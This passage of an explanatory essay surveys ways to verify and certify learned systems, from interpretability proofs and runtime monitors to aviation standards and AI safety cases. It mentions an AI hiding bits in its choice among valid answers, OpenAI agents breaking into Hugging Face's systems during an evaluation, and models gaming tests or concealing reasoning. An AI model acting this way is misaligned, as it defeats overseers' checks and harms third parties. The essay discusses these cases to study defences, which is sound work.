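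Ladner and Althoff then used a verifier to prove a limit on how far each stand-in can depart from the model. In an early layer of GPT-2 the limit was below 1, but the model's own values can change by about that much when someone swaps in a synonym. The limits were worse in later layers. Retraining one stand-in with verification in mind cut its limit by about 90%, but the verifier could still guarantee that a feature would stay in place for only two or three of the top 20. Some changes in the top features may be correct, since the model itself changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the single-word replacements.

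Each of these proofs covers one layer. Verifiers can't yet track a set of sentences through the whole model, so the researchers built each layer's input set from values they had observed there. A rewording could produce values outside that set, and the proofs wouldn't cover it.

*Interactions between crosscoder features*, which has Gross as one of its contacts, tries to prove something about a complete model. It uses a crosscoder, a stand-in that describes many layers at once with a single list of features. Previously, people had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. With this method, one general procedure could turn any crosscoder into a proof. The possible error grows from layer to layer according to

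error after this layer ≤ *K* × error after the previous layer + new error,

where *K* is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If *K* is 2 and each layer adds a new error of 0.001, the limit is about 1 after ten layers and about 1,000 after 20.

The researchers applied this to a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. Bounds within a single layer were strong enough to guarantee something, but the bound for the whole model was not. Much of the error came from several features acting on the same unit at once, because the proof follows only the strongest. Training the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps raised the strongest feature's average share from 30% to 60% while barely reducing the accuracy of the description. A more basic problem was that, even without any proof, the crosscoder's description preserved only 13% of what the last layer contributed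 to the model's performance, compared with over 90% for the first layer.

### Estimates in place of worst-case proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers could deal with compounding errors by estimating what typically happens instead of proving what must happen. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, has made such estimation its main project. In ARC's heuristic arguments, researchers assume that quantities are unrelated unless somebody has found a connection, then calculate an estimate from the network's parameters.

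If the inputs to the earlier two-input network, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), are independent and follow bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then x₁ + x₂ follows a bell curve with standard deviation √2, and its average after ReLU is 1/√π, or about 0.564. The same is true of x₁ − x₂, so the average output is about 1.128. This calculation is exact and doesn't require running the network. In deeper networks, the values no longer follow bell curves exactly. ARC's method tracks their averages, spread and some finer statistics from layer to layer, and ignores the rest.

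Such estimates are attractive mainly because they might reveal failures too rare to find by testing. The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical catastrophe that happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Finding that out by testing alone would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three probabilities separately would take about three million. ARC doesn't expect people to read its explanations, so an explanation could be as large and incomprehensible as the network, provided an algorithm can use it to make accurate estimates.

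The latest results, from Wu, Lecomte and colleagues' *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), are for simple networks with random parameters, before any training. For networks 256 units wide, their best methods were about 1,000 times as efficient as random sampling when the network had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when it had four. With eight, the most detailed versions of the methods did worse than sampling. On four-layer networks, one method could estimate probabilities near one in 570,000 to within 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. That many samples would usually include no such event.

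They also proved that for a fixed number of layers, their method beats sampling once the networks are wide enough. The theorem assumes a particular type of unit and describes the average error over random networks, so it guarantees nothing about any single trained model. Training creates the kind of connections between parameters that the method assumes are absent. Wu and colleagues think that finding those connections may require following training as it happens.

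An estimate can also fail without warning if it misses a connection, whereas a proof based on an incomplete explanation gives a visibly weak bound. Suppose the three conditions for the catastrophe are related in a way nobody noticed, and all hold together once in 10¹² runs. The estimate is then too low by a factor of a million, and a few million tests would probably not expose the mistake.

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) admits that an estimator built on such assumptions "could have terrible performance". He responds that every badly wrong estimate has a structural reason, and that adding this reason to the argument will correct the estimate. This is a conjecture, and it helps only after someone has found the reason. He also says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using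 it in this way. A commenter on an earlier overview, *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research*, urged ARC to do more to validate its assumptions. The person who replied called the comment probably the best critique of the agenda so far.

In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director describes the project as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which the director thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which the director gives less than a 50% chance. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete, and thinks that if the approach is going to fail, ARC may well find out within 6 to 12 months.

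## Written software that checks or confines a learned component

Engineers who can't prove much about a learned component can surround it with written software and prove something about that software instead. That software may override the component's actions or check its answers. Engineers can also turn what the component has learned into a program and use the program in place of the component.

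### A monitor that knows when to brake

The Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, combines a sophisticated controller, which may be a neural network, with a simple one that engineers trust. A runtime monitor checks the system during use and lets the sophisticated controller act as long as the simple one could still keep the system safe. When the simple controller is about to lose that ability, the monitor switches control to it. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller used control laws from the older 747.

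In a car, the simple controller might do nothing but brake. If the car is moving at *v* metres per second, the brakes take *t* seconds to act, and they then slow the car by *a* metres per second every second, it needs a distance of

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

to stop. The first term is the distance the car covers before the brakes act. Braking then lasts *v*/*a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, which gives the second term. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 5 m/s², the car needs 10 + 40 = 50 metres. The monitor therefore has to start braking before the gap to a stationary obstacle falls below 50 metres.

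The proof works like a loop-invariant argument. The car starts with enough room to stop. The monitor lets the network drive for another moment only if there will still be enough room afterwards, and otherwise brakes. So there is always enough room, and the car never hits the obstacle. The proof doesn't depend on the network's parameters, so it still holds if engineers retrain the network or replace it.

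The guarantee depends on the assumed numbers. On a wet road that halves the braking to 2.5 m/s², the car needs 90 metres to stop. The formula also assumes a constant speed during the delay. If the network could make the car accelerate at 2 m/s² in that half second, the car would need about 54 metres even with the full braking of 5 m/s², so the monitor has to prevent this acceleration or allow for it.

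A monitor can also be too cautious. One that treats the car in front as a stationary obstacle would require a 50-metre gap in moving traffic. If both cars travel at 20 m/s and brake equally hard, 10 metres is enough, because the car in front also needs 40 metres to stop. If the car in front can brake at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 metres and the gap has to be 25 metres. Someone has to choose among these assumptions, because the proof doesn't establish which is right.

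The guarantee fails if the monitor gets the distance from a learned perception system that misjudges it. Suppose the system reports 50 metres when the obstacle is 45 metres away. The monitor brakes as designed, and the car hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s (25 km/h). If engineers knew that the reported distance was never more than 5 metres too long, they could set the threshold at 55 metres. But no margin helps if the perception system misses the obstacle altogether. Engineers can seldom prove a limit on the system's errors because they can't specify what it should recognise.

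A monitor is most useful when it can measure what it needs without a learned component. Radar, for instance, measures the distance to an object without determining whether the object is a pedestrian. Radar also makes mistakes, and a second sensor helps only to the extent that the two don't fail at the same time.

The simple controller must also be able to reach a safe state. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that switching everything off does not make a car safe, and that even hard braking can be dangerous with a lorry close behind. They suggest that an automated car could have a full set of rules for the conditions its designers planned for, and a smaller set for its backup system to follow in other conditions.

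*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay by Nora Ammann, describes a variant called black-box Simplex, in which the monitor checks whether two more steps under the advanced controller would take the system somewhere the backup could not recover from. If so, the backup takes over at the next step. Engineers therefore never have to prove that the advanced controller is safe over a long journey.

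### Answers that come with a certificate

For some tasks, a learned system can produce a certificate along with its answer. The certificate is extra information that a small trusted program can use to confirm that the answer is right. The program rejects any answer whose certificate fails the check, so it catches wrong answers however large or opaque the learned system is.

Certificates work best when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. To show that 8,051 is not prime, a system can offer the factors 83 and 97 as a certificate, and the checker multiplies them. For the largest of four numbers, the certificate could be the position of the largest, but the checker would still have to compare that number with the other three, which is all the six-line program does.

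A certificate can even prove that no better answer exists. Suppose a workshop makes *x* tables and *y* chairs and wants the greatest profit, 3*x* + 2*y*. It has labour for four items (*x* + *y* ≤ 4) and timber for two tables (*x* ≤ 2). A learned planner proposes two of each, for a profit of 10, and supplies the multipliers 2 and 1 as a certificate. The checker multiplies the labour limit by 2 and the timber limit by 1, then adds them:

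2(*x* + *y*) + *x* = 3*x* + 2*y* ≤ 2 × 4 + 2 = 10.

No plan can earn more than 10, and the checker has established this without searching through plans. For a problem with thousands of products, finding the multipliers takes substantial computation, but checking them still requires only multiplication and addition.

AI-written proofs of software work the same way, with the kernel of a proof assistant as the checker. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a checker for formal proofs can be only a few hundred lines of code. But the certificate can be very long, for example when a neural network verifier has to write out every case it considered.

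A controller can also have a certificate, such as a Lyapunov function, which gives each state of the system a number that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If the number falls by at least a fixed fraction at every step, the system must approach the target. For example, if a heating controller halves the temperature error at each step, the square of the error is a Lyapunov function because it falls by three-quarters each time. For a complicated controller, engineers can train a second network to act as the Lyapunov function. They then have to prove that its value falls from every state, not just the ones they tested, so the checker may have to be a neural network verifier, which is large and has bugs of its own.

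A correct answer can still carry a hidden message. If a timetable problem has 1,024 equally good solutions, an AI system could encode ten bits in its choice among them. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique as well as correct. The system can then only give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. Where this requirement is too strict, engineers could limit the system's freedom to choose among solutions.

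Many of the tasks that people most want learned systems for have no certificate that written software could check. No certificate could prove that a photograph shows a pedestrian, because no definition of a pedestrian exists for the checker to use. Nothing in a weather model's output today can prove that it will rain tomorrow. Translation, medical advice and most conversation also lack certificates.

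A filter in front of a chatbot also can't rely on a certificate that a prompt is harmless. The theorem in Apostol Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) doesn't seem to establish that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, although NIST, the US standards agency where he works, announced in June 2026 that he had proved this. The theorem limits what a checker can prove about the length of the programs that could output a given prompt, not which prompts a filter can block. It doesn't rule out a filter that rejects every prompt, which would withstand every attack. NIST's conclusion may well be true of filters that let useful prompts through, but how often attackers succeed is better evidence for it than the theorem.

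### Turning a trained policy into a program

Engineers can also use a trained network to build a simpler program, then leave the network out of the finished product. The network learns a policy, which is a rule that chooses an action in each situation. If engineers can turn that policy into a decision tree, a nested series of comparisons that ends in an action, they can verify the tree with much simpler tools.

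Suppose a car never exceeds 20 m/s and is controlled by a decision tree that runs every tenth of a second. The tree keeps the car's speed constant if the gap to a stationary obstacle is at least 60 metres, and brakes otherwise. The worst case for keeping speed constant is 20 m/s with a gap of exactly 60 metres. By the next decision the gap is 58 metres, which is more than the 50 the car needs to stop, so this branch is safe. A larger tree has more branches, but each covers a region with straight edges that a solver can handle.

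A decision tree trained only on recordings of a neural network's choices works badly, because a small mistake can put the tree in a situation the network never got into, where it has no example to follow. In 2018, Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published VIPER, a method that runs the tree and records what the network would have done in each situation the tree reached. It then trains a new tree on the old and new examples together, giving more weight to situations where a wrong action would do more harm, and repeats the process. The researchers extracted a tree for a toy version of the video game Pong and proved that it never loses. They also proved that another tree keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. In these tests the trees performed as well as the networks.

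Both tasks are tiny, and their inputs are meaningful quantities such as position and speed. A tree that compared individual pixels would be enormous and unreadable. The proof also applies only to the tree, so a company that verifies the tree but ships the network because it drives more smoothly has proved nothing about its product.

Later work extracts programs from networks as well as trees. In 2024, Eric Michaud and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on 62 algorithmic tasks and automatically converted what the networks had learned into Python. The method solved 32 of the tasks, including 13 that GPT-4, a leading language model of the time, could not solve by writing code directly.

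Language models now write much better code, so developers can have them write a program for a task instead of training a neural network to do it. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program, measures the results and keeps the best versions. It found a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres that, according to Google, recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Google preferred the rule to one from deep reinforcement learning partly because engineers could read it, debug it and predict its behaviour. People can start to verify a program they can read, but readability alone does not guarantee that it is correct.

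Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a widely used software-testing library, doubts that this will go very far. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says he is happy to use explicit software wherever it works better, but he expects machine learning to keep its lead in the tasks it does best, so people will still have to deal with the risks of those systems.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

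Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees for powerful AI systems whose workings nobody understands. They use the name Guaranteed Safe AI for a family of approaches with three parts: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows to what extent the system meets the specification under the world model. The braking monitor is a small example of this kind of approach.

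| Part | In the braking example | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Equations of motion, with limits on delay, braking and sensor error | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model that experts have fully audited, or one proved to follow from physical laws |
| Safety specification | The car never reaches the obstacle | The impressions of a group of human judges | A formal statement covering every relevant kind of harm |
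| Verifier | The stopping-distance proof | Ad hoc tests | A sound limit on the probability of failure |

The specification may allow a stated probability of harm, so the verifier doesn't have to show that failure is impossible. Agustin Martinez Suñe made this point in reply to Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which describes supporters as believing they can guarantee failure rates of 0%.

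The argument for this approach starts with the limits of testing, especially when a system faces attackers or can recognise a test. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later cut the rate to under 0.4% a decade. This is a good argument for theory, but engineers achieved that reduction with calculations and safety margins rather than formal proofs of whole bridges.

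The best argument for checking an AI system against a world model is that the model may be much simpler than the system. The rules of chess fit on a page, while a policy that plays chess well may take millions of parameters. A verifier that applies the rules can reject an illegal move without any account of why the policy chose it. So people may be able to audit a world model even if they cannot understand the AI.

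A written specification also gives regulators and the public something definite to dispute, and rival countries could check a proof without trusting each other. Once a specification and a verifier exist, applying them to the next system should take much less work than a new round of testing.

### Whether anyone can model enough of the world

Dickson's first objection is much like Fetzer's objection to program proofs, which is that proofs apply to symbols and not to physical things. His example is the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal tool to check that bugs in the lander's software would not make it fail. The check did not cover the atmosphere, the parachute or a faulty transistor. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so perfect software would leave about 80% of that risk.

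Biology is much harder to model than a landing. One example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a system that checks whether a genetic sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Dickson thinks this would require simulating a human body of about 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one minimal cell for 20 minutes. Collecting the starting data would also be hard, since Google researchers spent years mapping a millionth of one human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes.

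Ammann replies that a model can be true without being exact. A model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is enough to prove that a part which melts at 80 won't melt. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation because it allows everything that could really happen, and perhaps some things that couldn't. It also doesn't need complete starting data. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose narrower goals, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain listed pathogens. That avoids simulating a body, but it gives no protection against unlisted pathogens, which their broader example was meant to cover.

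An overapproximation can be too loose to be useful, as Seshia and colleagues warned about models of traffic. In a comment on Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound approximations are feasible for the systems at issue, and describes the whole agenda as vaporware. He had attended the workshop where researchers drafted *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. He objects that supporters talk about well-understood, closed settings when arguing that the method is feasible, but about the most advanced AI when arguing that it is necessary.

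He also says that monitoring a system during use would be pointless for anyone who believed in the guarantee. This is unfair, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and a monitor can detect when it isn't. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot trained in a simulation that represents the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. Nobody has proved how accurate the springs are, but a monitor could compare the ball's real path with the predicted one and switch to a backup if they differed.

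Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for what an imperfect model does to a guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If a system acts ten times a second using a model that is wrong at most once in a million steps, the guaranteed probability is 96.5% after an hour (36,000 steps) and 42% after a day. The real probability may be much higher, but the proof doesn't establish that. This is a strong reason to verify short stretches and keep a backup ready, as black-box Simplex does.

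Supporters also answer that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that they at least write theirs down. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that writing them into a world model only moves the problem, since somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would prefer engineers to spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that good enough world models are possible. It would, but the AI's model might exist only in its parameters, in a form that people could neither audit nor use in a proof.

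### Whether anyone can specify harm

A car can avoid objects without a general theory of harm, but a chatbot's effects depend on who reads its answer and what they do next. Dickson points out that a genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context, so a specification against misinformation can't simply require the truth. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that such terms are vague, and add that a measurable stand-in for harm may track it well until a powerful system optimises for the stand-in. A rule that a chatbot must never give advice it "believes" to be harmful would be easier to state, but no one could check it without first finding a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs.

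Ammann's main reply is that engineers can specify which states a particular system must avoid without writing down everything people value. For example, a power-grid controller might have to keep voltage and frequency within set limits. If there is a backup controller, the requirement is narrower, because the system only has to stay in states from which the backup can recover. She also notes that other approaches to AI safety face much the same gap between what people write and what they mean.

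These replies are convincing for power grids but much less so for persuasion. Another commenter asked Ammann how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests giving the model a set of possible human behaviours and proving safety for all of them. If the set includes people whom the right words could talk into anything, almost no message can be proved safe, but a proof that excludes such people assumes that the danger doesn't exist.

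Robin Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that any approach based on specifying correct behaviour has fundamental limits, and cites a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. This is a worst-case result, like the one for ReLU networks. A design can tolerate it by rejecting whatever it can't verify in time, though it may then reject a great deal.

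### What Safeguarded AI has produced

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) initially led by Dalrymple, was supposed to be the largest test of these ideas. The plan was to show AI systems doing valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade the world to release powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

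That plan has changed a great deal. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained why it had stopped a strand of work on specialised machine learning. Dalrymple had come to expect that ordinary AI progress would soon produce many of the abilities he wanted to fund, and he thought it more likely than not that he would select none of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for modelling and proof. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, as its *Safeguarded AI* page records. Ammann took over as director, with Dalrymple as an adviser.

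Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme's new aim is a set of open-source tools with which many AI agents can produce verified software and models, while people concentrate on checking the specifications. The first target is secure software, though a controller with a monitor and a backup remains a possible application.

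The thesis reports no measured results. Its evidence that verified systems resist attack comes from an earlier American military programme, HACMS, in which specified software components such as the seL4 kernel survived sustained attempts to break into real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. Among ARIA's own projects, a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of the processes and begun working with industrial partners. A call for teams to build verified security-critical software, and for others to attack it, closed on 1 July 2026, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

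## Certification standards and safety cases

Regulators must decide whether a system may enter service, usually without a complete proof or enough test hours to confirm a failure rate of one in a billion. In aviation, regulators and manufacturers have agreed in advance what evidence a developer must produce. They assumed that people would write the software line by line, so regulators are now working out which requirements still make sense for a trained network.

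### How DO-178C ties code to requirements

DO-178C is the main standard for software on aircraft. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that both the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept it as a way to get software approved. The amount of work it requires depends on the worst effect a failure could have.

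| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | MC/DC, branches and statements |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Branches and statements |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Statements |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | None | 0 | None |

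A level is not a failure rate, which testing couldn't confirm anyway. The standard requires more thorough work at the higher levels instead.

At Levels A to C, much of that work is traceability, which means linking every requirement to its code and tests, and every line of code to a requirement. Engineers write the tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests execute.

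Suppose a programmer debugging the largest-number program left in an instruction to skip any reading of 41. No requirement mentions 41, and none of the test lists contains it. The coverage report shows that the skip instruction never ran. Engineers then have to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the instruction shouldn't be there. Coverage therefore helps them find software behavior that nobody asked for.

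A trained network could also ignore 41, but it would have no separate instruction that a coverage report could expose. The table shows what happens when engineers apply the main kinds of DO-178C objective to a network's parameters.

| Objective | Applied to trained parameters |
|---|---|
| Requirements are detailed enough to write the code from | No equivalent, because training chooses the values |
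| Every line traces to a requirement | No parameter belongs to one requirement |
| Tests exercise the whole structure | Any single test does |
| Tests check every requirement | Possible, but the requirement may be only an accuracy rate |
| The software stays within its time and memory limits | Still applies, and is often easier to show |
| Engineers record and control every change | Still applies, and extends to the data and the training run |

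The code that multiplies a neural network's matrices can be assessed under DO-178C in the usual way. This establishes that the aircraft's computer runs the network correctly, but not that the network performs its task well.

### What EASA asks for instead

EASA uses learning assurance, which it defines as the planned work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the model meets its requirements and provides "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities" (quoted by Bezzecchi and colleagues). Generalisation means performing well on inputs outside the training data.

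The developer first defines the operating domain, the conditions in which the model may be used. For a network that finds the runway in a camera image, these might include daylight, visibility above five kilometres, a paved runway and a set range of heights. A conventionally programmed monitor can then switch the network off when the aircraft leaves those conditions.

The domain also determines what the data must contain. EASA expects developers to set requirements for completeness, accuracy and correct labels, check the data against them, and record how each version of the model came from its data. No dataset can contain every combination of conditions, since ten factors with four values each have over a million combinations. Developers must therefore argue that some factors don't affect one another, and record-keeping can't replace the judgement this requires.

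For generalisation, EASA wants a bound with a number in it. One classic bound says that, except with probability δ, a model's error rate on new inputs exceeds its error rate on the training data by at most

√((ln *N* + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*),

where *n* is the number of training examples and *N* is the number of different models that training could have produced. The transformer that finds the largest of four numbers has 8,320 parameters. If each takes 32 bits, *N* is 2^266,240. With 384,000 training lists and δ = 5%, the formula gives 49 percentage points. A network with no errors in training could still, as far as this bound can tell, be wrong on nearly half of all new lists. A separate test of 10,000 random lists without an error would bring the limit down to 0.03%. Researchers have tighter formulas, and EASA has funded a project called MLEAP to look for practical ones, but independent test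 data will probably provide most of the evidence for some time.

Robustness covers small disturbances, noise and abnormal conditions. Developers must also show that the model doesn't perform worse after it is moved from the training computers to the aircraft's smaller processor. If they change that processor later, they have to work out which evidence to produce again, because the earlier approval doesn't carry over automatically.

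For now, EASA will accept only models that finished learning before installation and learned from labelled examples. It will not accept them at Levels A or B.

### An unfinished standard and an approved network

The FAA started from individual projects instead. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude, to replace an algorithm that needed much more computation. The network is Level D software, and the pilot decides whether to take its advice. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the FAA and the company agreed on how to show compliance, based on the network's design, operating domain, training data and test results. This was a favourable case because the older algorithm can presumably supply a right answer for any test input, while a runway detector has no such reference.

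European and American engineers are also writing a joint standard for learned systems, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The two bodies responsible, EUROCAE and SAE International, reported in their slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) that the first American ballot produced about 1,800 comments and that they aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, due on 31 December. The first edition is to cover systems only up to Level C and exclude those that keep learning in flight.

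EASA's rules are also unfinished. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that the agency has made a first proposal and plans a second in 2026, which would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA describes the first proposal as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Until the rules are final, the agency can approve individual products under special conditions.

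The FAA worries that the draft standard focuses more on how developers build a model than on the finished model. D'Amour and colleagues' work supports this concern, because they trained 50 copies of one classifier that behaved differently, yet records of a careful process would have looked much the same for all of them.

Goodloe discusses the alternative of licensing a learned system that replaces a pilot, as regulators license human pilots. A pilot's licence depends partly on an exam, which a machine could take. But human candidates must also reach a minimum age and may spend years under a mentor who can turn away people who panic in a crisis. Nobody knows how to test a network for what those years provide.

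### Four standards for one car

A learned pedestrian detector can fail for several reasons, and the car industry covers them in different standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a memory fault that changes one of the detector's parameters. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still prevent an accident. The rating determines how much work they must do.

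The detector could also miss a person in a dark coat while every component works as designed. ISO 21448 covers hazards like this, which come from the limits of a design, as well as hazards from foreseeable misuse. It classifies situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers reduce the known hazards by changing the design or restricting where and when the system operates. They look for unknown hazards by testing and driving, and have to argue that few enough remain. This is difficult because they can't count situations they haven't thought of.

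ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, connects two older road-vehicle safety standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, to the development of learned components. Engineers derive requirements for the model and its data from the car's safety requirements, and they monitor the model's performance after release. The standard would apply, for example, if a pedestrian detector missed wheelchair users because its training photographs contained none.

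UL 4600 covers the whole self-driving vehicle. It requires the manufacturer to write a safety case, but sets no pass mark for the detector. The manufacturer must also choose measurements that would reveal if a claim in the safety case stopped being true on the road. For example, if the case assumes that the detector misses a pedestrian for more than half a second in at most one in a million encounters, the manufacturer has to measure that rate in service and respond if it rises. The manufacturer must also revise the safety case if an update undermines any part of its argument.

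These standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. Countries that apply UN Regulation 156 require manufacturers to have a system for managing software updates and to check whether an update affects the vehicle's approval. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which contain little about learned driving software.

### Approving a medical device's updates in advance

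The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission when a change could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A company that wants to retrain a model every few months could spend much of its time waiting for decisions. Since 2022, US law has therefore allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device.

The FDA's guidance divides the plan into three parts. The first describes the intended changes. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the new version. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes.

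Suppose a network screens retinal photographs for disease and works with one type of camera. The plan might let the company retrain it for a second type, using at least 5,000 new photographs, and release the update only if it detects at least 90% of cases with each camera. The company would need a new submission to screen for a different disease.

This arrangement suits learned systems because the FDA approves a procedure and limits on the result, rather than particular parameter values, which will change anyway. A plan is optional, but once the FDA has authorised one, the company has to follow it or seek approval in the usual way.

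The test must remain fair through repeated updates. If an update that falls slightly below the required standard has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the company tries 20 such updates on fresh samples, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Reusing the same test photographs creates a different problem, because developers gradually learn which changes improve results on that particular set. The protocol therefore needs to limit the number of attempts and specify when to replace the test data.

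### How a safety case works

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The top claim states what the developer wants people to accept. Smaller claims support it, evidence supports the smaller claims, and the argument explains why the claims and evidence together are enough.

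For example, a company uses the transformer to display the highest temperature in its four server rooms. The top claim is that staff will notice any overheating room in time to prevent damage. Damage takes at least 20 minutes to occur once a room passes 50 degrees.

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The display is right whenever all four readings are between 15 and 50 | The network's answers on all 1,679,616 such lists |
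| An alarm sounds whenever any reading exceeds 50 | A proof about the alarm's six lines of written code, and a weekly test of the bell |
| Staff can cool a room within ten minutes of an alarm | Timed drills |

The argument is that the alarm doesn't depend on the network. If a room passes 50 degrees, the bell rings whatever the display shows, and the staff have ten minutes to spare. A mistake by the network at higher temperatures can't prevent this.

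The top claim could be false even if all three supporting claims are true. The alarm and the display use the same sensors. If one sensor sticks at 20 degrees while its room heats up, the display correctly shows the highest reading, the alarm correctly stays silent, and the servers overheat. The evidence is sound, but the argument also needs a claim that the readings match the actual room temperatures, which no one thought to include.

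Someone looking for support for the three claims will find plenty and may never think of the sensor. Critics therefore say that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. The forum post *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* reports the same concern about AI, that asking people to argue for safety may encourage motivated reasoning. Nancy Leveson, the software-safety researcher who tested the 27 program versions with John Knight, has long argued that engineers should look for ways a system is unsafe.

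In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Its safety case, finished the year before, should have identified the danger of fuel reaching a very hot pipe. In 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that work on the safety case had suffered from a general assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

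In a forum post, the AI researcher Joshua Clymer defends safety cases by arguing that writing them makes researchers think more clearly. He gives the example of a fault too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur among a model's many users. Writing a safety case probably does help the writer in this way, but a regulator also needs a reader with the time, access and incentive to find a fault such as a stuck sensor.

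### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Most standards concern products about to enter service. Developers of the most capable AI models also have to worry about training, since a model that can use tools may do harm before release. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scores for its actions. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

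OpenAI's guidelines cover a model's training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three* lists some of the measures. Developers would penalise models that exploit flaws in their tests and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. Automated graders wouldn't see a model's chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach it to hide its reasoning. Developers would also store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. If no one responded to a priority alert in time, the training run would pause automatically.

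Some of the rules address confirmation bias. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes AI training safety guidelines") describes a dissent report, for which someone outside the group that wrote the safety case looks for flaws in it and assesses the risk separately. The training team must reply. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the training run. These precautions are sensible, but everyone involved works for the company, which has an interest in producing the model.

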